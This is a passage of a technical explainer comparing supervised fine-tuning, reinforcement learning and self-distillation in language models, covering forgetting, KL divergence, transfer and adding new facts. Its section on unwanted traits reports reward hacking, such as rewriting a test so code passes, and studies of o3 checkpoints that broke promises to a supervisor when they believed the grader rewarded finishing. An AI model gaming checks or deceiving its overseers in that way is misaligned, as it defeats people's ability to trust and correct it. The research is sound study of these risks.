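Every other perfect policy is further from the base model. If the demonstrations come from a teacher who always writes C, a model that copies them exactly ends up $\log(1/0.1)\approx 2.30$ nats away. It scores no better than the closest perfect policy, and it no longer writes B, the correct answer that the base model wrote more often than C.

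Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers gives exactly the three-to-one split. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to this nearest policy under idealised conditions. The title is their name for RL's tendency to converge to a policy close to the starting policy, among those that solve the task.

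The proof assumes that each training step fits the filtered answers almost completely, but real training takes small steps. If small policy-gradient steps act directly on the example's three logits, B gains faster than C because the model samples it more often. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, B has a probability of about 0.95 and C about 0.04, and the policy is 1.02 nats from the base model. At the same accuracy, the three-to-one split would be 0.86 nats away, and a model that gives C a probability of 0.98 would be 2.16 nats away. In this example, RL therefore ends up near the base model but not at the nearest solution, and it loses some variety.

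### Divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. In each case they compared SFT with RL that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated tests, including tests of common sense, programming and following instructions, and the robot model's forgetting on opening and closing drawers. A low learning rate reduces both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

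As RL improved the new skill, scores on the old tests stayed nearly flat. Models trained with SFT matched RL on the new task only by losing much of their old performance, and the loss was largest in mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Some of the forgetting in the mathematics result may have been temporary. SFT there ran for at most two passes over long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and Ren and colleagues found that scores drop early in this kind of training and can recover later. Still, the forgetting involved more than a change in answer format. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the base model, similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, on a scale where 1 means no change.

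Finding out what determines forgetting required many training runs, so the experiment used a small network and a simple task. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, the network had to output any digit of the same parity, so 4 was a correct answer for a picture of an 8. SFT trained the network on one arbitrary convention, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while RL accepted any correct answer. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify.

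The KL divergence between the base and the trained network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well under all the training methods. A curve fitted to it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes accounted for 58% at best. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. It is a convenient warning sign because a developer can compute it during training without testing any old abilities.

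The proof concerns KL(new‖base), while the 96% is for the opposite direction, KL(base‖new). The choice hardly matters in the digit task, where KL(new‖base) accounted for 93%. But in the example with A, B and C, KL(base‖new) is infinite for every perfect policy, because each gives A a probability of zero. If 1% remains on A, the three-to-one split is 2.09 nats from the base model and the copy of the C-only teacher is 3.25. The three-to-one split is still closer, but most of each figure now comes from removing the wrong answer, which any successful training has to do.

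If staying close to the base model protects old abilities, SFT should protect them too when its demonstrations are close to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a network to classify pictures of digits, using SFT targets that kept the correct answers for each picture in the same proportions as the base network gave them. With these targets, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. This is their best evidence that the choice of target matters more than the choice between SFT and RL, but they ran this control only on the digit task. For a language model, nobody can list all the correct answers to a prompt and their probabilities.

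### Fresh samples and the other features of RL

RL trains on the model's own answers, makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely, and often includes a KL penalty. SFT differs on all three. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of the first two differences on the chemistry questions. They compared GRPO with a simpler on-policy method that only makes right answers more likely, and SFT with SimPO, an off-policy method that also makes wrong answers less likely. The simpler on-policy method behaved like GRPO and SimPO behaved like SFT, so of these two differences, training on the model's own answers was the one that mattered.

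Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with other tasks. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks and on mathematics and safety. For SFT, they used answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and kept only the correct ones. The table shows the change in percentage points on the trained task, followed by the average change on the other tests. REINFORCE is a classical policy-gradient method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare an answer with others to the same prompt.

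| Model | Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval (instructions) | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU (general knowledge) | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown (arithmetic) | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
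| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT taught instruction-following better than GRPO did, but it usually caused large losses on other tasks. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages explains why it learned more, but not why it forgot so little. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also changed little, except when the Llama models were trained on IFEval.

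Some of the performance drops after SFT are too large for lost knowledge alone to explain. AlpacaEval compares a model's chat replies with GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. The SFT model had probably started to answer ordinary requests as if they were arithmetic puzzles.

Chen and colleagues also tested Self-SFT, which samples five answers to each prompt from the starting model and fine-tunes it on the correct ones. In the example with A, B and C, this means aiming for the three-to-one split, which is only 0.92 nats away. Yet Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting. After training on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on the other tests, compared with 28.9 when it was trained to imitate the 70-billion-parameter teacher.

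The trained model had in fact moved far from the base model, even though its target was close. On IFEval, the same Llama model ended at a divergence of 52.4 after Self-SFT, 61.1 after SFT on the teacher's answers and 2.6 after GRPO. A property of the policy gradient may explain why. If the model samples its own answers, the average direction that makes them more likely is zero:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

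Once every sampled answer is right, on-policy updates cancel out on average. But SFT on a stored set of answers keeps raising the probability of those particular wordings after the model has learned the task.

In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass and is then trained on the correct ones. On two Qwen models, this matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also came close to GRPO's results, which fits Hou and colleagues' finding that SFT generalised best when it imitated a model already trained with RL. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without sampling new answers at every step. Self-distillation, which trains a model towards its own output with extra information in the prompt, also relies on keeping the training data close to what the model would write.

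### Two directions of divergence from an ideal policy

Lambert explains these results through a different divergence, the distance to an ideal policy instead of the distance to the base model. SFT minimises KL(ideal‖model), where the demonstrations are samples from the ideal. RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ minimises KL(model‖ideal), and its ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

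Chen and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$. A reward of 1 then multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so the ideal in the example is almost exactly the three-to-one split.

Chen and colleagues compared forgetting under SFT-like and RL-like objectives using bell curves in place of language models, and found that the result depended on whether the model had one curve or two. When a single curve had to move from an old task to a new one, the model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task under the SFT-like objective, KL(ideal‖model), and 0.70 under the RL-like one, KL(model‖ideal). This fits the usual intuition that SFT should forget less, because KL(ideal‖model) penalises a model for missing anything the ideal policy produces, while KL(model‖ideal) lets it cover only one part. When the model had two curves, one on the old task and one free to move, it forgot less under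 the RL-like objective, which left the old curve almost untouched. The SFT-like objective drew probability away from the old curve to cover the new target, and the model lost 0.12.

A language model is probably closer to the second case, since it can use largely separate habits to write code and letters. But when the free curve had to move further, training with the RL-like objective also began to cause forgetting. RL may therefore protect less against forgetting when the model is trained on tasks very unlike anything it already does.

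The link between divergence and forgetting is also looser in these experiments than in the digit task. Across two small models, three tasks and three methods, the correlation was 0.52. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU at a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown at a divergence of 34.9. Pooling tasks makes the test harsher, because Countdown produced large divergences under every method. But even within MMLU, the same model forgot less after ordinary SFT (11.9 points) than after Self-SFT, although its divergence was higher (9.2). Divergence is useful for comparing runs on one task, but it is a poor basis for a universal safe limit.

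### From retention to transfer

Drift from the base model can explain some failures that researchers have described as memorisation. Chu and colleagues' navigation model could already follow relative directions before further SFT, so a method that changed the model less would have kept that ability.

Staying close to the base model can't explain how a model becomes better at something it never practised. The base model itself has zero divergence, and it has learned nothing new. When RL on mathematics improved Huan and colleagues' model in science, the model must have changed in a useful direction, which can't be determined from the size of the change. A small change isn't necessary for such gains either. Ren and colleagues' long SFT runs greatly changed how the model answered, and its scores in science and programming still rose.

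### Checking and solving

Much RL for chat models begins with people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use it to score new answers in RL. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training directly on the choices should do at least as well. The reward model can't contain more information than the choices it learned from, and sampling new answers from the chat model adds none.

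Swamy and colleagues explain RL's advantage by proposing that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku with three short rules, but solving one takes skill. Likewise, a modest number of comparisons may be enough to learn what a good summary contains, but too few to learn how to write one. RL then searches only among models that score well under some simple checker, a much smaller set than all possible models. Swamy and colleagues compared several hypotheses in theory and in experiments, and found the most support for this one. It predicts that RL's advantage should shrink on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing it.

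The account only partly fits RL on mathematics, where the checker doesn't have to be learned because a program compares the final number with a known solution. That solution is also information from outside the model, so the source of the gain is less puzzling. But the search argument still applies, because a correct final number is a simple requirement, and a method that meets it on thousands of different problems is more likely to be general.

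### Problems of medium difficulty

GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, suggest that this accidental filter is why RL generalises. SFT trains on every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

They tested the idea with SFT alone, on Qwen models that take images. The model answered each training question eight times. Lu and colleagues called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise, then trained separate models on equal numbers of each. The first task was naming the object in a photograph, with artistic pictures and unusually confusing photographs as OOD tests. The second was locating an object from a description, with two OOD sets of descriptions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the percentages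 correct were:

| SFT data | Objects, trained type | Artistic pictures | Confusing photographs | Locating, trained type | OOD descriptions (Ref-L4) | OOD descriptions (Lisa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 | 86.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 87.1 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 67.7 |

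In object naming, training on the hard questions improved performance on the trained task as much as training on the medium ones did, but lowered it by 14 points on artistic pictures. The differences were small when the task was locating objects. Lu and colleagues also report that SFT without the hard questions generalised better than GRPO and took less compute.

The harm may come from the labels as much as from the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the dataset's word, so a question could be classed as hard because the model gave a reasonable synonym in all eight attempts. Training on such questions teaches the model one dataset's naming conventions. Hard questions are also, by construction, those whose demonstrations the model was least likely to write, so removing them makes the SFT data more like the model's own output. Explanations based on difficulty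 and on closeness to the model therefore predict much the same result here.

Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT distinguishes between the two explanations for forgetting. Its training data contained only answers the model had generated itself, and excluded every question the model got wrong in all five attempts. The model still forgot heavily. Dropping hard questions is also a poor rule for knowledge injection, because it removes questions that are hard because they depend on facts the model hasn't learned.

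### Features inside the model

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of transfer in the models' internal activity. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with RL on the same data. They used a sparse crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity of several models with one shared list of features, each active on only a few tokens. Because the list is shared, researchers can see whether a feature belongs mostly to the base model, the SFT model or the RL model.

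Most features were common to all the models. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then stayed fixed, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training. To find the features behind transfer, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. For each task, they identified the features that were more active in the RL model at the final token, then kept only those they had found for every task. Disabling this small set of features made the RL model worse at a range of tasks, and amplifying them improved the base model, even on tasks not used to find them.

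Intervening in this way gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show what the features do. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score 20%, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, the SFT model 19.6% and the RL model 50.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, scored 77.6% before any further training, so the smaller base model probably failed because of how it gave its answers, not because it lacked common sense. A feature that separates its failures from the RL model's successes on every task could therefore be making the model commit to an answer in the expected form. That would help users, but it is a narrower ability than general reasoning.

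### Unwanted traits that earn reward

RL strengthens whichever of a model's existing behaviours the reward favours, including bad ones, and staying close to the base model doesn't prevent this. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that B passes the check through a shortcut, such as rewriting the test that the code was meant to pass. Even the policy nearest to the base model then uses the shortcut 75% of the time, up from 30%.

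The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how fast such a trait spreads under GRPO, with an equation borrowed from population genetics. If a share $\pi$ of rollouts shows the trait, and those rollouts have an average advantage $g$ higher than the rest, the log-odds $L$ of the trait grow at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A rare trait grows slowly because the model seldom shows it and so seldom gets rewarded for it. With constant $g$, going from 1% to 2% takes nearly as long as going from 2% to 50%. A check early in training could therefore miss a trait that later takes over. The report's developers found that frequency after SFT and advantage under the reward, taken together, predicted the outcome of RL better than frequency alone.

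A more general trait is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader (the program or model that scores it) will reward, even against the wishes of its users or developers. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an honest model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If each copy favours what it was taught graders reward more than the other does, the model is following the grader.

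They applied this to checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 that used RL to build capabilities and had no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives these rates of broken promises:

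| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. It could have scored well on an ordinary honesty test that looked like a graded one. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, where the grader's influence grew during RL while that of other authorities changed little. The experiment has no SFT-only model for comparison, so it shows a drawback of this RL run but doesn't show that SFT is better.

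The effect may depend on the model and on how much RL it has had. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such change. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This offers a way to investigate such differences between models.

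Variety in the training tasks may be one of those pressures. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and several other studies found that varied data help a model generalise. But variety also favours working out what the grader rewards, because that works in every environment, while a trick that works in one fails in the next. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse RL therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, and with enough diversity it becomes dominant even when it starts out very rare.

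## Getting new facts into a model with SFT, RL and self-distillation

RL changes a model less than imitation does because it trains on answers the model already gives. It is also a poor way to add facts, because a reward can only strengthen a correct answer that the model has sampled.

### The chance of sampling a rare answer

Suppose a model answers one factual question 800 times during RL, each time with probability $p$ of being right. The chance of at least one correct answer is

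$$1-(1-p)^{800}$$

For $p=0.005$ this is about 98%, so RL almost certainly has a correct answer to reinforce, and that answer then turns up more often in later groups and is reinforced further. For $p=0.000001$ it is about 0.08%, so RL almost certainly has no correct answer to reinforce.

The calculation treats $p$ as fixed. In a real run, training on other questions also changes the model, so $p$ can rise before the model has given the answer.

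RL can add a fact by luck if there are few possible answers. For an unknown four-digit door code, 800 random guesses would succeed about 8% of the time and 10,000 guesses about 63% of the time. Rewarding a correct guess would give the model information it didn't have. But the expected number of attempts is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that an attempt is correct, so a name that the model would write once in a million attempts would take about a million rollouts.

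### Better recall of facts the model already holds

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL improves factual recall when the model can't reason first. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with GRPO and required them to answer each question with a single name or term. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded each answer right or wrong, and this grade was the reward. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so the models could not improve on the test by memorising training answers.

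They compared RL with three other methods. SFT trained on the correct answers. Rejection fine-tuning sampled five answers to each question, trained on one of the correct ones, and repeated this with the updated model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, used the correct answer and the model's most common wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the percentages correct were:

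| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA (obscure subjects) | SimpleQA (very hard questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| RL | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

On Natural Questions, RL raised Llama's score by 16 points and the other two models' scores by 13 and 14. A 72-billion-parameter model gained 15 points. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers from the models before RL helped very little, because the correct answer was usually not the most common one.

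The SFT models quickly learned the answers to their training questions, and their poor result was on a test of other facts. RL's lead over SFT varied by dataset. On PopQA, SFT achieved 73% to 96% of RL's gain, depending on the model.

Part of RL's measured gain may come from how the judge grades answers. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. People accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a rise of 8 points. The judge accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, which is good evidence that the models hadn't learned to fool it. But it rejected fewer correct answers after RL, so the models may also have learned to phrase answers in a way that it recognises as correct. The sample is too small to show how much of the 16-point gain this explains.

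### Where the gain comes from

After RL, the models did as well on Natural Questions with one or two samples as they had before RL with 16 to 32. With 256 samples, the gap between the original and RL-trained models was much smaller. So the original models could already produce most of the answers that they gave reliably after RL.

However, pass@256 is a weak test of whether a model holds a fact, because guessing also succeeds with that many attempts. If a model answers a question about a year by picking at random from 50 plausible ones, 256 samples will include the right year more than 99% of the time. RL also improved the models' single most likely answers to questions about facts that never appeared in training, which is better evidence that it draws on stored facts.

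RL was more likely to correct a wrong answer if the right one had been easier to sample before training. When the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, RL corrected about 52% of the model's mistakes. When it had never appeared, RL still corrected 6% to 13%. The model may still have contained those facts, because an answer with a probability of 0.005 fails to appear in 128 samples about 53% of the time.

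On SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4% or 5%, no training method changed any score by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to scarce rewards. This is plausible, because RL on Natural Questions also gained little when requiring an exact match with the reference answer made rewards rarer; Llama reached only 32.1%. But training on the easier datasets, where rewards were plentiful, didn't help with SimpleQA either, so the models probably lack many of the facts it tests.

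Yang and colleagues also tested which training questions were most useful. They grouped the questions by how many of 128 sampled answers were correct, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Questions with no correct samples made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full training set. Training on questions with 3 to 64 correct samples produced 70% of the gain, and training on those with 65 or more produced 31%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because each measures how much of the gain a group produced on its own in a separate run, not its share of the gain from the full set.

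A model can still learn from questions that yield no correct samples at first, because RL keeps sampling new answers to them. Each question got five rollouts in each of eight passes, or 40 in total. If each rollout had a 0.5% chance of being correct, about 180 out of a thousand such questions would produce at least one rewarded answer. The average reward on these questions started very low and then rose steadily. According to Lambert, developers commonly keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time, which would exclude these questions.

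RL therefore makes facts already stored in a model easier to recall, by turning a rare correct answer into the most likely one. Teaching a model the contents of a document that wasn't in its training data requires a different method.

### What SFT costs

SFT can teach a model a missing fact directly, but it can damage other abilities. *MIXSD* (2026) measures this damage with facts about an invented world of people, places and organisations, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each training question is about one relation, such as which organisation employs a given person. After SFT, Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered all the training questions correctly, but its average score on five other tests fell from 82.6 to 43.2.

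The model lost far more in mathematics than in programming or general knowledge. Its score fell from 92.6 to 23.4 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 94.2 to 33.2 on MATH-500, but only from 86.0 to 84.8 in programming and from 77.6 to 68.1 on MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The model had probably learned from its short training answers to respond without working anything out. It is less likely to have forgotten school mathematics, because it could still program almost as well as before.

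An analysis of wrong answers from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B supports this explanation. After SFT on the same facts, 96% of its responses to AIME competition problems were short answers with little or no reasoning. The model also used invented names where they didn't belong, for example answering an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley".

Short training answers can't be the only cause, though. A second dataset covered invented operations on numbers and included worked steps in every answer. SFT on it reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's average on the other tests to 16.6, an even larger loss.

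### Training answers in the model's own style

MixSD, the method that the paper introduces, has the base model rewrite the training answers. The model writes each answer one token at a time, with two versions of the prompt. One version contains the question and the correct answer, and the other contains only the question. At each position $t$, a random draw decides which version supplies the next token:

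$$y_t\sim\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,\text{answer},y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda\\[2pt] \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \lambda\end{cases}$$

Both versions continue the same text, and the model then trains on the finished answer with the ordinary SFT loss.

Suppose the new fact is that an invented person works for an invented company. The two prompts lead to much the same words at most positions, such as "She works for", but differ at the company's name, which only the prompt with the answer can supply. With $\lambda=0.3$, the prompt without the answer has a 30% chance of supplying the token there, in which case the sentence names the wrong company. A program checks each finished answer. If it is wrong, the model tries up to ten more times, and the program discards the example if every attempt fails. The new name is still an unlikely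 token, so the SFT loss gives it a large gradient, whereas DFT would make that gradient much smaller.

The table shows the percentage of new facts recalled, followed by the average score on the other five tests. It also includes on-policy self-distillation, in which the model trains on answers it wrote without seeing the fact.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
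| None | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| SFT | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

A higher $\lambda$ generally protects other abilities better but teaches fewer facts. The two larger models get most of this protection without mixing. At $\lambda=0$, the base model writes each response with the correct answer in its prompt, which avoids 33 of the 39 points that the 4-billion-parameter model loses under SFT. Mixing adds at most a few points for the larger models. It is essential only for the smallest model, which otherwise forgets more than it does under SFT.

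*MIXSD* attributes the better retention to training text that the base model finds more likely. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of tokens with a probability below about 0.03% fell from 28% in the SFT answers to 4% in the rewritten answers at $\lambda=0.3$. But the number of these tokens rose from 572 to 1,492, because the rewritten answers contained about 19 times as much text. The model still had to learn the unlikely tokens, but they were scattered through long passages in its usual style. Practice at writing such passages may also have helped preserve the model's habit of reasoning before it answers.

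SFT moved this model's weights less than MixSD did yet caused far more forgetting, so the size of the movement alone doesn't explain forgetting. Across 45 checkpoints, forgetting had a correlation of only 0.02 with the size of the movement, but 0.82 with a measure of how much the movement fell on the weights that most affect the base model's predictions.

MixSD is less effective at teaching real facts. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 3.4% of SimpleQA's questions correctly before training. After one pass over them, it answered 18.8% correctly with SFT and 10.5% with MixSD at $\lambda=0.3$. Its average score on the other tests was 26.6 after SFT and 76.2 after MixSD. A developer would therefore have to choose between teaching the model more than twice as much and keeping most of its other abilities.

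The trade-off looks better when replacing facts the model already holds. After training on 100 changed facts with SFT, the same model gave the new answer 100% of the time and averaged 35.3 on the other tests. With MixSD, it gave the new answer 97% of the time and averaged 76.0. MEMIT, which calculates changes to selected weights instead of training the model in the usual way, left the average almost intact at 81.6 but changed only 53% of the answers.

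### Learning from a better-informed copy

MixSD prepares its training answers in advance. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes new answers throughout training and has only the question to go on. A second copy of the model, the teacher, also has a demonstration or an article in its prompt. It doesn't write an answer of its own. Instead, at each token of the student's answer, the training program compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's:

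$$L=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the extra information. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so the student can learn a name it would never have sampled. The method can therefore add facts that RL with a right-or-wrong reward would almost never find.

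This depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose someone asks who won an election held after the model's pretraining. The student gives the wrong candidate a probability of 0.7 and the real winner 0.0001. The teacher, which has a news article in its prompt, gives the wrong candidate 0.02 and the winner 0.95. With the divergence in the formula, the gradient on the winner's logit has a magnitude of about 0.95, the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. With the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$, the gradient has the student's own probability as a factor, so its magnitude is only about 0.001.

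Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using a related method that compares the two copies on the given answer instead of a sampled one. After training on recent news, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 38% of questions correctly with the direction in the formula and 11% with the opposite direction.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, interpret on-policy self-distillation as RL with a reward that comes from the model itself:

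$$r(x,y,c)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

An answer earns a high reward if the extra information makes it more likely. This interpretation assumes that a model with a demonstration in its prompt behaves like the best policy close to the current one. In a test of this assumption on a software tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. With the demonstration, the model was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT. The theory uses the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but the formula's direction again gave the best results in practice.

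### Reciting a fact and using it

A model may learn to repeat an answer without being able to use the fact it contains. For example, it might list the regions that an earthquake hit, but leave out the affected country when someone asks which countries needed foreign aid that year. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended.

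GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles, and these formed an SFT dataset about five times as long as the articles themselves. Direct questions asked for details from an article. Indirect questions depended on the same facts without referring to them, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?" For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages correct were:

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
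|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles alone | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

On indirect questions, self-distillation scored within two points of a model that could read the article. SFT also did well, at 80%, so Shenfeld and colleagues exaggerate when they call its performance on these questions low.

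The comparison favours self-distillation because its teacher had both the article and the answer in its prompt, while SFT trained only on questions and answers. When the teacher had only the article, self-distillation scored 75% on direct questions. When the teacher had only the answer, which is the information SFT had, self-distillation scored lower still on direct questions and did worse than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues don't report results on indirect questions for these variants, so self-distillation's 18-point lead on those questions may also depend on the article.

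Zhu and colleagues found a much larger deficit. They trained three models on 400 questions about news from after the models' training data ended, using reworded questions and answers, and then tested them with the original wording. The percentages correct were:

| Model | Before training | SFT | On-policy self-distillation | Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 38.0 |
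| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 | 35.5 | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 48.3 | 5.8 | 45.8 |

The researchers were promoting a rival method, but they ran the released self-distillation code with the better direction of the divergence and tried several learning rates. Self-distillation did not come close to their method at any of these rates.

Several differences could explain the conflict with the disaster experiment. The news data had one short answer for each question and no article, whereas the disaster data had many questions about each article. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student with no knowledge of the subject writes wrong answers, and that the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide when they are computed on a wrong answer. This could happen when the answer is a name of several tokens. The teacher can correct the first token straight away, but it can't teach the second properly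 until the student has written the first one correctly. In SFT and in Zhu and colleagues' method, the correct first token is always in the context when the model learns the second.

The news test shows that a model has learned more than the exact wording of a fact, but it doesn't require the model to draw a conclusion from the fact. The main recall test in *MIXSD* is narrower because it repeats the training questions. Another test in the paper requires reasoning, but the relevant facts are in the prompt, so it can't show whether the model can use facts stored in its weights.

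*MIXSD* does test whether a model can use what it has learned, in an experiment where the model applies invented number operations it has practised to new numbers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 73% of these right after SFT, 89% after MixSD with $\lambda=0.3$ and 91% after on-policy self-distillation. But Qwen3-8B scored lower with on-policy self-distillation (80%) than with SFT (87%). Learning a procedure is also different from learning a fact. Yang and colleagues' RL experiment doesn't test the use of new facts, because its test questions are about facts that weren't in the training data.

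### Forgetting under self-distillation

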